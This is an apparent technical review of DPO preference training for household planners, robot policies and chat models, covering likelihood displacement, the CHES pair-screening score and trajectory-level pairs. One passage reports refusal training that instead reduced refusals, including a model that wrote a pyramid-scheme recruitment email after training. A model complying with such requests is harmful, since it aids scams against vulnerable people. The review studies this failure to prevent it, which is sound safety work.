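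Greedy decoding, however, picks one token at a time, not a whole action. Suppose a planner gives a probability of 0.40 to turning the fan off, 0.35 to wiping it with a towel and 0.25 to wiping it with a sponge. Turning it off is the most probable action, but if commands begin with the verb, "wipe" has a probability of 0.60 as the first token, so the planner wipes the fan. Many planners write out their reasoning before the command, which adds places where one changed token can lead to a different action.

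Displacement can also be benign, because many tasks have several good solutions. Xu and colleagues give the example of putting a clean pan on a table. The demonstration may use the pan on the countertop, but any other clean pan in the house would also work.

Xu and colleagues sample new candidate actions from the current policy in every round of training. If much of the policy's probability has moved to bad actions, it could supply poor candidates for the next round even if it performs well when tested with greedy decoding.

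### Results for household planners

Wang and colleagues built their preference pairs by tree search. At each state, a seven-billion-parameter model proposed five actions. GPT-4o rated how much each would help, the simulator checked whether it was possible, and the search continued from the actions with high combined scores. When a branch reached the goal, the actions along it became preferred outputs and the alternatives at each step became rejected ones. The search produced about 15,000 preference samples, which the researchers used for training after SFT on 4,500 examples.

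Wang and colleagues' method, D²PO, applies the DPO loss to two kinds of pair at once. One kind compares actions and the reasoning for them. The other compares descriptions of the next state, where the preferred description fits the action taken and the rejected one describes the result of a different action. They also trained models with ordinary DPO on the action pairs alone. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in room layouts that appeared in training (549 tasks) and in new layouts (646 tasks).

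| Model | Layouts | SFT | DPO | D²PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Familiar | 44.6 | 53.9 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | New | 50.8 | 57.6 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Familiar | 41.4 | 49.5 | 54.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | New | 48.1 | 58.8 | 61.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | Familiar | 43.0 | 46.1 | 51.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | New | 50.3 | 52.3 | 57.6 |

Ordinary DPO beat SFT in every row. When the results are split by task type, DPO won 31 of 36 comparisons, tied one and lost four. All four losses were on heating or cleaning tasks, which take more than 12 steps on average. The largest loss in percentage points was for LLaMA-3.2 on cleaning tasks in new layouts, where success fell from 51.3% with SFT to 45.1% with DPO. Compounding errors could produce this pattern, but so could chance, because the largest loss amounts to seven tasks out of 113 and the other two models improved on the same tasks.

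Some of DPO's gains in task completion came with longer routes. In new layouts, LLaVA-1.6 completed 75.9% of the lamp tasks after DPO, up from 64.5%, but a score that gives less credit for longer routes fell from 52.4 to 51.5. DPO also reduced Qwen2-VL's errors unevenly. Actions taken before their prerequisites fell from 212 to 157 and inefficient actions from 141 to 93, but errors such as misusing an object, or reaching for one that does not exist, fell only from 144 to 141.

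Xu and colleagues also obtained pairs by search, using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of a plan and scores each action by their outcomes. Each round of their method, MCTS-EP, applies SFT to the search's successful runs and then DPO to pairs of actions with different scores. In the visual version of ALFWorld, a household benchmark, the full method completed 87% of tasks in an average of 9.9 steps. Without the DPO stage, success was still 87%, but the average rose to 11.8 steps. On heating tasks, success was higher without DPO (91%) than with it (82%). In WebShop, a simulated online shop, removing DPO cut the average reward from 0.81 to 0.68.

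Each of these variants that used DPO also used SFT on successful runs. The SFT raises the probability of good actions in every round and could repair some displacement, so the experiment does not show what DPO would do alone.

### Results for robot control

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to make π0.5, a vision-language-action model, safer. They ran the model 1,600 times on ten tabletop tasks. It completed the task 1,577 times, but in 202 of those runs it broke a safety rule, almost always by pushing another object more than 5 mm. They then formed 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe run from the same starting position. Both runs in a pair completed the task, so measuring success alone could not have distinguished them.

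The table shows results on 200 test runs from new starting positions. The last column is all completions minus unsafe ones. "Task-focused SFT" trained only on safe runs, with extra copies of those from the two tasks with the most violations. "Task-balanced" DPO drew pairs equally often from each task that had pairs.

| Training | Completed (%) | No violation (%) | Completed safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
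| None beyond π0.5 | 99.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Task-focused SFT | 99.5 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| DPO, pairs drawn uniformly | 98.5 | 87.5 | 86.5 |
| Task-balanced DPO, seed 0 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Task-balanced DPO, seed 1 | 97.0 | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Task-balanced DPO, seed 2 | 99.0 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Task-balanced DPO, mean | 98.7 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

Task-balanced DPO was safer than the original model with every random seed, and its average of 90.8% beats the 88.0% for task-focused SFT. But its worst seed completed only as many tasks safely as SFT did, and Fan and colleagues ran SFT with only one seed, so we don't know how much its results vary. These results are fairly good evidence that DPO improves safety here, but weaker evidence that it does so better than well-chosen SFT.

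Training on one task's pairs may also have harmed another. When Fan and colleagues drew pairs uniformly, a single task supplied 37% of them, and unsafe completions on a different task rose from one to five out of 20. Balancing the tasks may have helped, but the balanced runs also lasted twice as long and used different batches, so the cause is unclear. SFT had a similar but smaller side effect, adding two unsafe completions on one task while removing seven on another.

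Two other projects report gains from DPO. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a policy to prefer movements that matched a path drawn on the camera image, then applied SFT. Average success on the LIBERO benchmark rose from 76.3% to 79.4%. *NORA-1.5* (2025) reports that a policy on a real robot needed an average of 7.0 action chunks to grasp its target after DPO, down from 9.7.

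### Who measured displacement

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report probabilities for preferred actions. Chen, Jian and colleagues measured how much corrupting the camera image changed the distribution over actions, but this does not show whether the preferred action became more or less likely.

Fan and colleagues came closest. Their adapted loss uses $L$, the model's error in reproducing a recorded movement, in place of the negative log-probability:

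$$\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big\{\beta\big[(L^+-L^+_{\mathrm{ref}})-(L^--L^-_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\big\}\Big)+\lambda L^+$$

The plus and minus signs mark the safe and the unsafe run. The last term is ordinary SFT on the safe run, so this is not pure DPO. At the start of training, the gradient lowers the safe run's error with weight $\beta/2+\lambda$ and raises the unsafe run's error with weight $\beta/2$. With the final settings, $\beta=200$ and $\lambda=20$, the weights are 120 and 100. In preliminary runs with $\beta$ at 500 and 1,000, both errors rose, which for this policy is equivalent to both probabilities falling. If $\lambda$ was also 20 in those runs, the weights were almost equal, at 270 and 250 for $\beta=500$ and 520 and 500 for $\beta=1{,}000$. Fan and colleagues chose the smaller $\beta$ based on these training curves.

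Without such measurements, nobody can attribute the poor results on heating and cleaning tasks to displacement, because overfitting, noisy labels or chance could also explain them. Wang and colleagues suspected overfitting when D²PO stopped improving, or declined slightly, as they added data. Failures that look like displacement can also occur without any preference training. Lee and colleagues saw a planner repeat one action in a loop after SFT alone. Good results don't rule out displacement either, because greedy decoding can hide it.

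### Logging both probabilities

The basic measurement takes little compute. The trainer records the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs at regular intervals and plots them as two separate curves. Plotting the two implicit rewards works equally well, but plotting only the margin does not.

The curves should cover the whole run. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred output's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected output's fell throughout. *ACPO* (2026) shows a similar rise and decline in a vision-language model. By the end, the implicit rewards were about +2 for the preferred outputs and −25 for the rejected ones. *ACPO* calls this displacement, but a reward of +2 means the preferred outputs were still more probable than under the reference model. Displacement had not occurred by Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares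 the end of training with the start. The decline is still a reason to test an earlier checkpoint.

The trainer should also keep some pairs out of training and plot the same curves for them, because training may make a preferred action more likely only in the contexts it covers. For an agent, the held-out pairs should come from tasks or rooms not used in training, since neighbouring steps of one trajectory are nearly identical.

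Some decline is normal, as the previous section explained, so the curves need a baseline. One option is to sample outputs from the reference model for the held-out contexts and track their log-probability as well. If the log-probability of the preferred outputs falls less than that of these samples, training is still raising their probability relative to typical outputs. If it falls more, training is pushing down the outputs it should promote.

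A few pairs with very large falls in log-probability can dominate the mean, so the share of pairs whose preferred output has become less probable is also worth recording. The mean can also hide where in the output the fall occurs, which matters because most of a planner's output may be reasoning. A drop of 3 in log-probability, spread over 60 tokens of reasoning, makes each token about 5% less probable and may only reflect a change of wording. If the whole drop falls on the command's verb, the verb becomes one-twentieth as probable as before. Logging the command's tokens separately distinguishes these cases.

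Robot policies that turn continuous movements into tokens also need a measure of the distance between the predicted and the preferred movement. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that token probability does not correspond to the size of the movement error. If probability moves to the token for a slightly different joint angle, the robot may behave almost identically, and in that case the distance is more informative than the token probability.

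### Finding out which actions gained

Sampling actions for the same held-out contexts before and after training directly tests whether displacement is benign or catastrophic, which the two curves cannot show. The samples can be sorted into six groups: the preferred action or an equivalent, the rejected action, another safe and useful action, an unsafe action, an action the simulator cannot carry out, and text the parser cannot read.

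Measuring the rate of malformed actions takes many samples, because even an error rate of 1% per step spoils almost a fifth of 20-step runs. If 300 sampled actions contain no malformed ones, the trainer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. With only 30 such samples, the same confidence applies only to a rate below about 10%.

If a planner has a short list of permitted commands, the trainer can replace some of the sampling with exact calculation by computing the probability of each command and adding them up. One minus the total is the probability that the planner writes something outside the list. If the planner writes its reasoning first, the trainer has to repeat the calculation for several samples of reasoning.

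### Counting failures in complete runs

The trainer should also run the agent on whole tasks, starting before preference training so that existing faults are not blamed on that training. Xu and colleagues, for example, excluded one model from their experiments partly because it produced repetitive outputs. Useful measures include the share of actions that fail to parse or execute, the share of runs that repeat an action without effect, and the share that stop before reaching the goal or run out of steps. The tests should use the decoding method planned for deployment. A second set of runs with sampling can reveal displacement that greedy decoding hides.

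Task success and safety need separate counts. Zhang, Qu and colleagues tested 23 language models on planning tasks with hidden dangers in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026). The best planner failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous on about 28%. A low count of unsafe completions can also mislead, because an agent that completes few tasks has few chances to complete one unsafely. Of the 18 policies that Fan and colleagues tested on LIBERO, OpenVLA-7B had the fewest unsafe completions, at 10.8% of runs, compared with 17.0% for VLA-Adapter. But OpenVLA-7B completed only 69.4% of tasks, 58.6% safely, while VLA-Adapter completed 97.6%, 80.6% safely.

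Zhang and colleagues also found that, across their models, the rate of safe completion was close to the rate at which plans work multiplied by the rate at which plans avoid danger, whether or not they work. These two rates help explain why safe completion is low. Suppose it falls from 40% to 30% during DPO. If the rate of working plans has dropped from 80% to 60% and danger avoidance has stayed at 50%, probability has probably shifted to invalid or useless actions. If the rate of working plans is still 80% and danger avoidance has dropped to 37.5%, probability has probably shifted to valid but unsafe actions. None of the 23 models came from an experiment in preference training, so the product rule may be less accurate there, but both rates are still worth tracking.

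### From pattern to cause

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out which conditions produce each pattern in the two curves. The previous section gave the rate of change for the preferred output. The matching expression for the rejected output is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\;\propto\;\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2$$

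where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are again the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The rejected output therefore becomes more probable if the inner product exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. Yuan and colleagues saw both directions in practice. On held-out examples from a dataset of Reddit summaries, both log-probabilities tended to rise in one run and to fall in another, while the margin grew in each.

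A rise in the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected outputs is easy to overlook because the preferred output has become more likely, as intended. It can occur when both outputs share a format that was improbable before training, since learning the format makes both more likely. For a safety pair, it means that the dangerous action has become more likely than it was before training.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
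|---|---|---|
| Both fall | The gradients point in similar directions and the rejected output's is longer. A small fall is normal. | Compare the fall with that of samples from the reference model, then find which actions gained. |
| Both rise | The gradients point in similar directions and the preferred output's is longer, perhaps because of a shared, unfamiliar format. | Count how often the agent takes the rejected action in complete runs. |
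| Only the rejected output falls | The inner product is smaller than both squared lengths. This is the intended result. | Test contexts where the rejected action is correct, such as wiping the fan once it is off. |
| The preferred output rises, then falls | Its gradient may have shortened as it became more probable. | Compare complete runs from checkpoints before and after the peak. |
| The preferred output rises on training pairs but falls on held-out ones | The policy has fitted its training contexts, or updates from other pairs are interfering. | Sample actions in the held-out contexts and look for a task that dominates the data. |

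The conditions in the first three rows describe one small training step on one pair. Over a whole dataset, pairs affect one another, so a curve can suggest a cause but not prove it. The case for displacement is much stronger if the preferred action has lost probability in the same contexts where the agent now fails, and the actions that gained probability cause those failures. A trainer can test this by repeating the run with a change that keeps the preferred action's probability up. If the failures persist, displacement is not their main cause.

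## Choosing and screening preference pairs

A trainer who suspects displacement can start by changing the data. DPO tends to lower the preferred output's probability when the two outputs in a pair produce similar hidden states in the model, so removing such pairs should limit the drop. The most controlled evidence comes from chat models that write a single reply, because researchers can change the pairs while keeping most of the training fixed.

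### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues turned their theorem about long outputs into a score for each training pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. "Hidden embedding" is another name for a hidden state. The score sums the hidden states $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ from that theorem over each output:

$$S^+=\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h^+_k,\qquad S^-=\sum_{k=1}^{|y^-|}h^-_k,\qquad \mathrm{CHES}=\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\lVert S^+\rVert^2$$

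The first term is large when the two outputs produce similar hidden states. The second, the preferred output's similarity to itself, is subtracted because learning one token of the preferred output usually helps the model learn the others, which offsets the downward push from the rejected output. The formula has the same form as $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^+\rVert^2$, but with summed hidden states in place of gradients. The gradient expression is positive when DPO lowers the preferred output's probability, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in that probability.

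Identical outputs score zero, although the score's name suggests they would score highest. The score is positive only if $S^-$ extends further than $S^+$ in the direction of $S^+$. One-token outputs also score zero, because the only hidden state involved is the prompt's, which they share. The score is therefore uninformative for pairs such as "No" over "Never", where the tokens' output vectors matter instead.

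In a small example, the preferred output has two tokens with hidden states (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their sum is (2, 1), which has a squared length of 5. Every rejected output also starts with (1, 1), because the first hidden state depends only on the prompt.

| Rejected output | Later hidden states | Sum | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 7 − 5 = 2 | 1.75 − 1.25 = 0.50 |
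| Different | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 − 5 = −1 | 1.00 − 1.25 = −0.25 |
| Different and longer | (0, 1) three times | (1, 4) | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.50 |

The third output is no more like the preferred one than the second is, but its two extra tokens raise the score from −1 to 1. Real models have the same problem. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat replies rated by a language model, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different replies were positive, so almost every extra token in the rejected reply raises the score. Removing the pairs with the highest scores would then leave mostly pairs with long preferred replies, and DPO could teach the model to be wordy. The length-normalised version in the last column avoids this by using the average hidden state of each output instead of the sum:

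$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}=\langle\bar h^+,\bar h^-\rangle-\lVert\bar h^+\rVert^2,\qquad \bar h^\pm=\frac{S^\pm}{|y^\pm|}$$

### Testing the score against edit distance

Pal and colleagues had linked displacement to a simpler measure of similarity, edit distance, which is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one output into the other, usually divided by length. But edit distance is a poor measure of similarity in meaning. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" are one edit apart despite having opposite meanings, and two polite refusals may share few words.

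Razin and colleagues compared the two measures on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and about 9,700 from AlpacaFarm, a set of human preferences. They ranked the pairs by CHES score and took five subsets of 512 pairs: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one pass and recorded how the log-probability of the subset's preferred replies changed. They then repeated this, ranking the pairs by edit distance and by the inner product of the two replies' last hidden states.

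On UltraFeedback, the CHES ranking of subsets exactly matched their ranking by degree of displacement. Preferred replies lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO. The other two measures had almost no predictive value. When subsets were ranked by either one, preferred replies gained probability at nearly every percentile, and the few falls were small.

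This is good evidence that the score finds pairs that cause displacement, at least over short runs (each had only 16 updates, with batches of 32). It is less clear how much of the score's success comes from length, because the test used the version without length normalisation, and the rejected reply was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. One of Llama-3-8B's ten lowest-scoring pairs prefers a 508-token recipe for crab bisque to a 16-token fragment that contains no recipe. The difference in length can be measured without hidden states and might have predicted part of the result by itself, but Razin and colleagues did not include it among the measures they compared.

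### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same paper has the clearest case of displacement making a model less safe. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 85% of 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse such requests. Both models already refused most of them. For each request, the model under training generated two replies, which made the preference pairs on-policy. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not, and a refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. If both replies had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

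Because the models were already fairly safe, both replies were refusals for over 70% of the requests. One pass of DPO then cut the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out requests. In one example, Llama had refused twice to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote it after training. The training data contained no harmless requests, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

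When both responses in a preference pair are refusals, they differ in wording. The refusal they share mostly cancels in the gradient, as negation did in the example of "No" over "Never", so the remaining differences drive the update. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals was not the cause.

Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than mixed pairs. Razin and colleagues trained separately on the pairs of refusals and the pairs of non-refusals, and the refusal rate fell both times. The fall is more surprising for the pairs of refusals, because with two non-refusals DPO pushes the model towards a reply that complies with an unsafe request.

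### Three remedies compared

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the damage: keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, adding an SFT term that rewards the preferred reply's probability, and replacing the on-policy pairs with human-labelled ones. The human-labelled replies come from SORRY-Bench's collection, which, according to *Safety Game* (2025), has 16 model-written replies per request, each marked as a refusal or a fulfilment. Each new pair contained one refusal and one fulfilment. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred replies.

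| Training data and loss | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on-policy pairs, DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| All on-policy pairs, DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Human-labelled pairs, DPO | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| Lowest-scoring 5% of on-policy pairs, DPO | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering increased refusals more than the SFT term did, although the preferred replies still lost a great deal of probability. That probability likely went to other refusals, in which case filtering made the displacement benign without stopping it. A trainer who judged these runs only by the log-probability of the preferred replies would have chosen the SFT term, which stopped the displacement but improved behaviour less. This is a further reason to sample outputs after training.

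However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the CHES score. Five per cent of about 370 training pairs is 18 pairs, just over half a batch, while one pass over the full set takes about 12 updates. The filtered run therefore probably had far fewer updates as well as cleaner data. Less training could explain why refusals did not collapse, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again above that. A run on a random 5% of the pairs would have helped separate the effect of filtering from that of shorter training, but the paper does not report one.

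Training on the human-labelled pairs differed from training on the original ones in more than the labels. Different models wrote the replies, and the learning rate was a fifth as high because Razin and colleagues chose the largest rate that kept training stable for each dataset. The result shows that DPO can work well on clearly distinct pairs, but not how much of the improvement comes from their distinctness.

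### How far the results apply

The refusal experiment used models of two and eight billion parameters and had a single aim. *Safety Game* points out that labels of this kind do not measure whether a refusal is useful, for instance whether it offers a safe alternative. Razin and colleagues also did not test whether the filtered models had begun to refuse harmless requests. Discarding 95% of the data is also a much greater loss when a trainer wants a model to learn many things.

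Razin and colleagues say that displacement may often be benign in ordinary instruction tuning, where DPO has a good record and many different replies are acceptable. They leave open whether CHES filtering helps there.

Whether filtering helps may depend on which responses gain probability. A chat model is no worse if probability shifts from one good recipe to another. Refusal training and mathematics problems have clear wrong answers, and Razin and colleagues note that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics because few replies are correct. Filtering is therefore most worth trying where few outputs are good or some alternatives are dangerous.

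### Using the difficult pairs instead of discarding them

Pairs that are hard to tell apart may still contain useful information. Researchers define "hard" in different ways, and the definitions do not select the same pairs. Some use the difference between the scores a judge gives the two outputs, and others use the difference between the outputs' log-probabilities under the reference model. CHES instead measures how similar the outputs' hidden states are.

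*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and found that larger differences between the judge's scores gave better models. Its method, MixDPO, therefore applies DPO to the pairs with larger differences, largest first, and then SFT to the preferred replies of the rest. With a threshold of 0.5 points, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs went to SFT. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, MixDPO's length-adjusted win rate was 14.4%, against 9.4% for ordinary DPO. This comparison is imperfect because the ordinary DPO model came from another group. Using the pairs below the threshold for SFT also worked better than discarding them.

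The gain did not extend to Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a judge model, where MixDPO scored 16.6% and ordinary DPO scored 20.4%. MixDPO's results also depended heavily on the threshold. At 1.5 points, about half the pairs went to SFT, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training.

In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a pair "noisy" if the two outputs' log-probabilities under the reference model differ by at most 3, whether or not the pair's label is correct. They train on the other pairs with DPO, then use the noisy ones in a second stage called comparison-based preference optimisation (ComPO). ComPO is a zeroth-order method, which tries small changes to the model and checks their effect without computing a gradient.

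Each ComPO update starts with 1,600 to 1,800 random changes $z_i$ to the weights of the model's output layer. A change passes if it makes the preferred output more probable and the rejected output less probable. The method sets $c_i=-1$ for a change that passes and $c_i=+1$ for one that fails, then combines them:

$$u=\sum_i c_i z_i,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\,p\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

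Here $\theta$ stands for the output-layer weights, $p$ for the share of changes that passed and $\gamma$ for the step size. The weights move towards the changes that passed and away from those that failed. ComPO also sets very small entries of the update to zero and skips the update unless more than 20% of the changes passed.

Unlike the DPO loss, the check guards against displacement by rejecting any change that lowers the probabilities of both replies, however much it widens the gap between them. In one trial on a single pair with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the preferred reply's log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728, and the rejected reply's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both moved in the right direction, though the preferred reply became only about 3% more probable. Other trials, on one pair for each of two models, gave the same pattern or almost no movement. These single-pair trials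 are too little evidence to show that ComPO prevents displacement across a dataset.

The table gives win rates in per cent after DPO on all pairs, after DPO without the noisy pairs, and after adding ComPO on 100 noisy pairs. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for length.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: all | Without noisy | With ComPO | Arena-Hard: all | Without noisy | With ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
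| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6 | 32.9 | 35.8 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 23.1 |

Removing the noisy pairs made almost no difference. Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that the log-probability difference is an imperfect sign of an ambiguous pair, and suggest that CHES might separate pairs better. ComPO raised every AlpacaEval 2 score but hardly changed Arena-Hard scores, except for Mistral-7B Instruct, whose score clearly fell. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that this drop may come from shorter replies, since Arena-Hard can favour long ones.

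The gains may also be smaller than those in the table. For Mistral-7B Instruct, the 26.2% equals the best of five runs reported elsewhere in the paper. Those runs averaged 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the average gain over ordinary DPO was about one point. ComPO is also slow. At the reported speed of 600 trial changes in 50 seconds on 30 GPUs, 100 updates with 1,600 changes each would take about 3.7 hours. It is reasonable to try with spare hardware and few pairs, but the evidence does not yet justify making it standard.

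A small difference in log-probability is an especially poor reason to discard a pair when its outputs are short. In the running-fan example, the reference model gave wiping the fan a probability of 0.60 and turning it off 0.30. Their log-probabilities differ by only 0.69, so Chen, Chen and colleagues' threshold would classify the pair as noisy, even though the difference between its outputs is exactly what the robot needs to learn. *P²-DPO* (2026), which trains vision-language models to describe images more accurately, instead discards pairs with an extreme difference in either direction and keeps the central 95%, including those near zero.

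### A screening procedure

The following order puts the cheap checks first. The thresholds are starting points, since each depends on the judge, the model and the task.

1. Decide what each pair should teach, and keep it only if the outputs differ in that respect. For refusal training, that means one refusal and one harmful reply. This needs only labels, and it removes the kind of pair that did the damage in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues did not test this rule separately on on-policy pairs.

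2. If all the outputs for a prompt are alike, sample more of them. A model that refuses 80% of the time gives one reply of each kind in 32% of pairs, but four samples include both kinds 59% of the time and sixteen samples 97%. Real prompts vary, and a model may refuse some of them every time. For those, the trainer can take the missing output from another model or from human-labelled data. Kim and colleagues give a further reason to add good outputs from elsewhere: the DPO loss gives no direct signal about outputs that the data never contain.

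3. Require a clear difference in quality and a good preferred output. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current recipe. Its developers sampled four replies per prompt, had a judge model score them and paired the best with the worst. For helpfulness data, they kept a pair only if the best score was above 6 and the difference was at least 2. Pang and colleagues' three subsets support the rule about differences. The minimum score matters because beating a terrible reply does not make a reply good.

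4. Remove near-duplicates and limit differences in length. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) filters out near-duplicates using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, with a cut-off of 0.95. The LLM-jp-4 developers dropped pairs in which one reply was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that DPO would not teach length instead of quality. A trainer should treat the overlap rule with care if one word can reverse the meaning, as in "turn the fan on" and "turn the fan off".

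5. Compute the length-normalised CHES score with the model that is about to be trained, and read the highest-scoring pairs. This takes one forward pass over the data, with no training. Scores from another model do not carry over, because hidden states differ between models. If many high-scoring pairs teach nothing useful, train once without them and once on a random subset of the same size, with the same number of updates. Filtering has earned its place only if it beats the random subset in sampled behaviour.

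6. Keep the removed pairs. If their preferred outputs are good, they can serve as demonstrations for SFT, as in MixDPO. A pair with two bad outputs should not, since SFT would raise the probability of one of them.

7. Check what the remaining pairs cover. Screening pairs one at a time can leave a thousand examples of one lesson and none of another. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, represent each pair by the difference between its outputs' average hidden states and select pairs whose differences point in varied directions. With 30,000 of 259,000 safety pairs, they recovered most of the safety gains of training on the full set. A simple count of pairs per task and per type of hazard will already reveal the largest gaps.

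## Building preference pairs for agents that act over many steps

A chat model's reply is one output, so a preference pair is two replies to the same prompt. An agent produces a series of actions, and each action changes the context for the next. Before screening pairs, the trainer has to decide how much of that series to include in each pair.

### Trajectories, steps and branches

Let $h_t$ be the context at step $t$, which includes the instruction, the latest observation and the history so far, and let $a_t$ be the action. The change in an action's log-probability since the reference model is

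$$\rho(a\mid h)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h)$$

A trajectory pair compares two complete attempts at the same task. Its margin is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T^+}\rho(a_t^+\mid h_t^+)-\sum_{t=1}^{T^-}\rho(a_t^-\mid h_t^-)$$

The full probability of a trajectory also includes the chance of each response from the environment, but those chances are the same for both models and cancel. A step-level pair takes one action from each attempt, which gives $\rho(a_i^+\mid h_i^+)-\rho(a_j^-\mid h_j^-)$. A branch pair compares two actions in a single context:

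$$\rho(a^+\mid h)-\rho(a^-\mid h)$$

Suppose one robot turns on the tap, soaks the towel, turns off the fan and wipes it. Another opens a cupboard, turns on the tap, soaks the towel and wipes the fan while it is running. The trajectory margin has eight terms, one for each action, and only two concern the dangerous decision, namely turning off the fan in the first run and wiping it in the second. DPO also pushes down the probability of turning on the tap and soaking the towel in the second run, although both actions were correct. With enough varied pairs, these irrelevant updates should largely average out, but agent datasets are often small.

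Because both actions in a branch pair share a context, training can also shift probability from wiping to turning the fan off. After two trajectories diverge, each context has either a preferred action or a rejected one, but not both. In contexts from the failed run, training only lowers the probability of the actions taken, and the pair contains no information about what the agent should do instead.

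The DPO derivation also requires both outputs in a pair to follow the same context, because only then does the term $\beta\log Z$ cancel. A step-level pair with two different contexts leaves a remainder, $\beta\log Z(h^+)-\beta\log Z(h^-)$, which the loss omits.

The drawback of a branch pair is that the whole margin has to come from two outputs in one context. At $\beta=0.1$, 90% confidence requires the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the rejected one's to grow 3.5-billion-fold relative to the reference model. Two ten-step trajectories can spread that change over 20 actions, so that each action's probability changes by only a factor of three.

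### Pairs of whole trajectories

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin et al., 2024) introduced exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO). ETO first trains an agent with SFT on expert trajectories. The agent then attempts each training task once, and each attempt that earns a lower reward than the expert trajectory becomes the rejected half of a pair, with the expert trajectory as the chosen half. DPO trains the agent on these pairs, and the cycle can repeat with the improved agent.

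Compared with SFT alone, ETO raised Llama-2-7B's average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 in WebShop, from 67.2 to 72.4 on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Trajectory pairs can work well even though they assign credit to individual steps imprecisely.

Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld improved for two rounds of ETO and later declined, while ALFWorld scores fell below the SFT level in the second round. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because every round reuses the same expert trajectories. Displacement could produce the same decline, and rewards alone are not enough to tell the two apart. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that ETO treats a failed run as wrong from its first action, even though the mistake may come much later.

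*SDPO* (2025), which trains agents for social conversations, points out that ETO extends DPO to whole interactions without a rigorous proof. DPO's derivation still works if the environment always responds to the same actions in the same way, because the actions alone then determine the trajectory, which can be treated as one long output. It no longer holds exactly if the responses involve chance, because the agent would have to control that chance to produce the ideal distribution over trajectories.

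Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, proposed a different loss, DMPO. They replace the usual KL penalty with one on how often the agent takes each action in each context. An early action affects how often all later contexts occur, so its term appears again at every later step. Adding up these repeats gives each action in the trajectory margin a weight:

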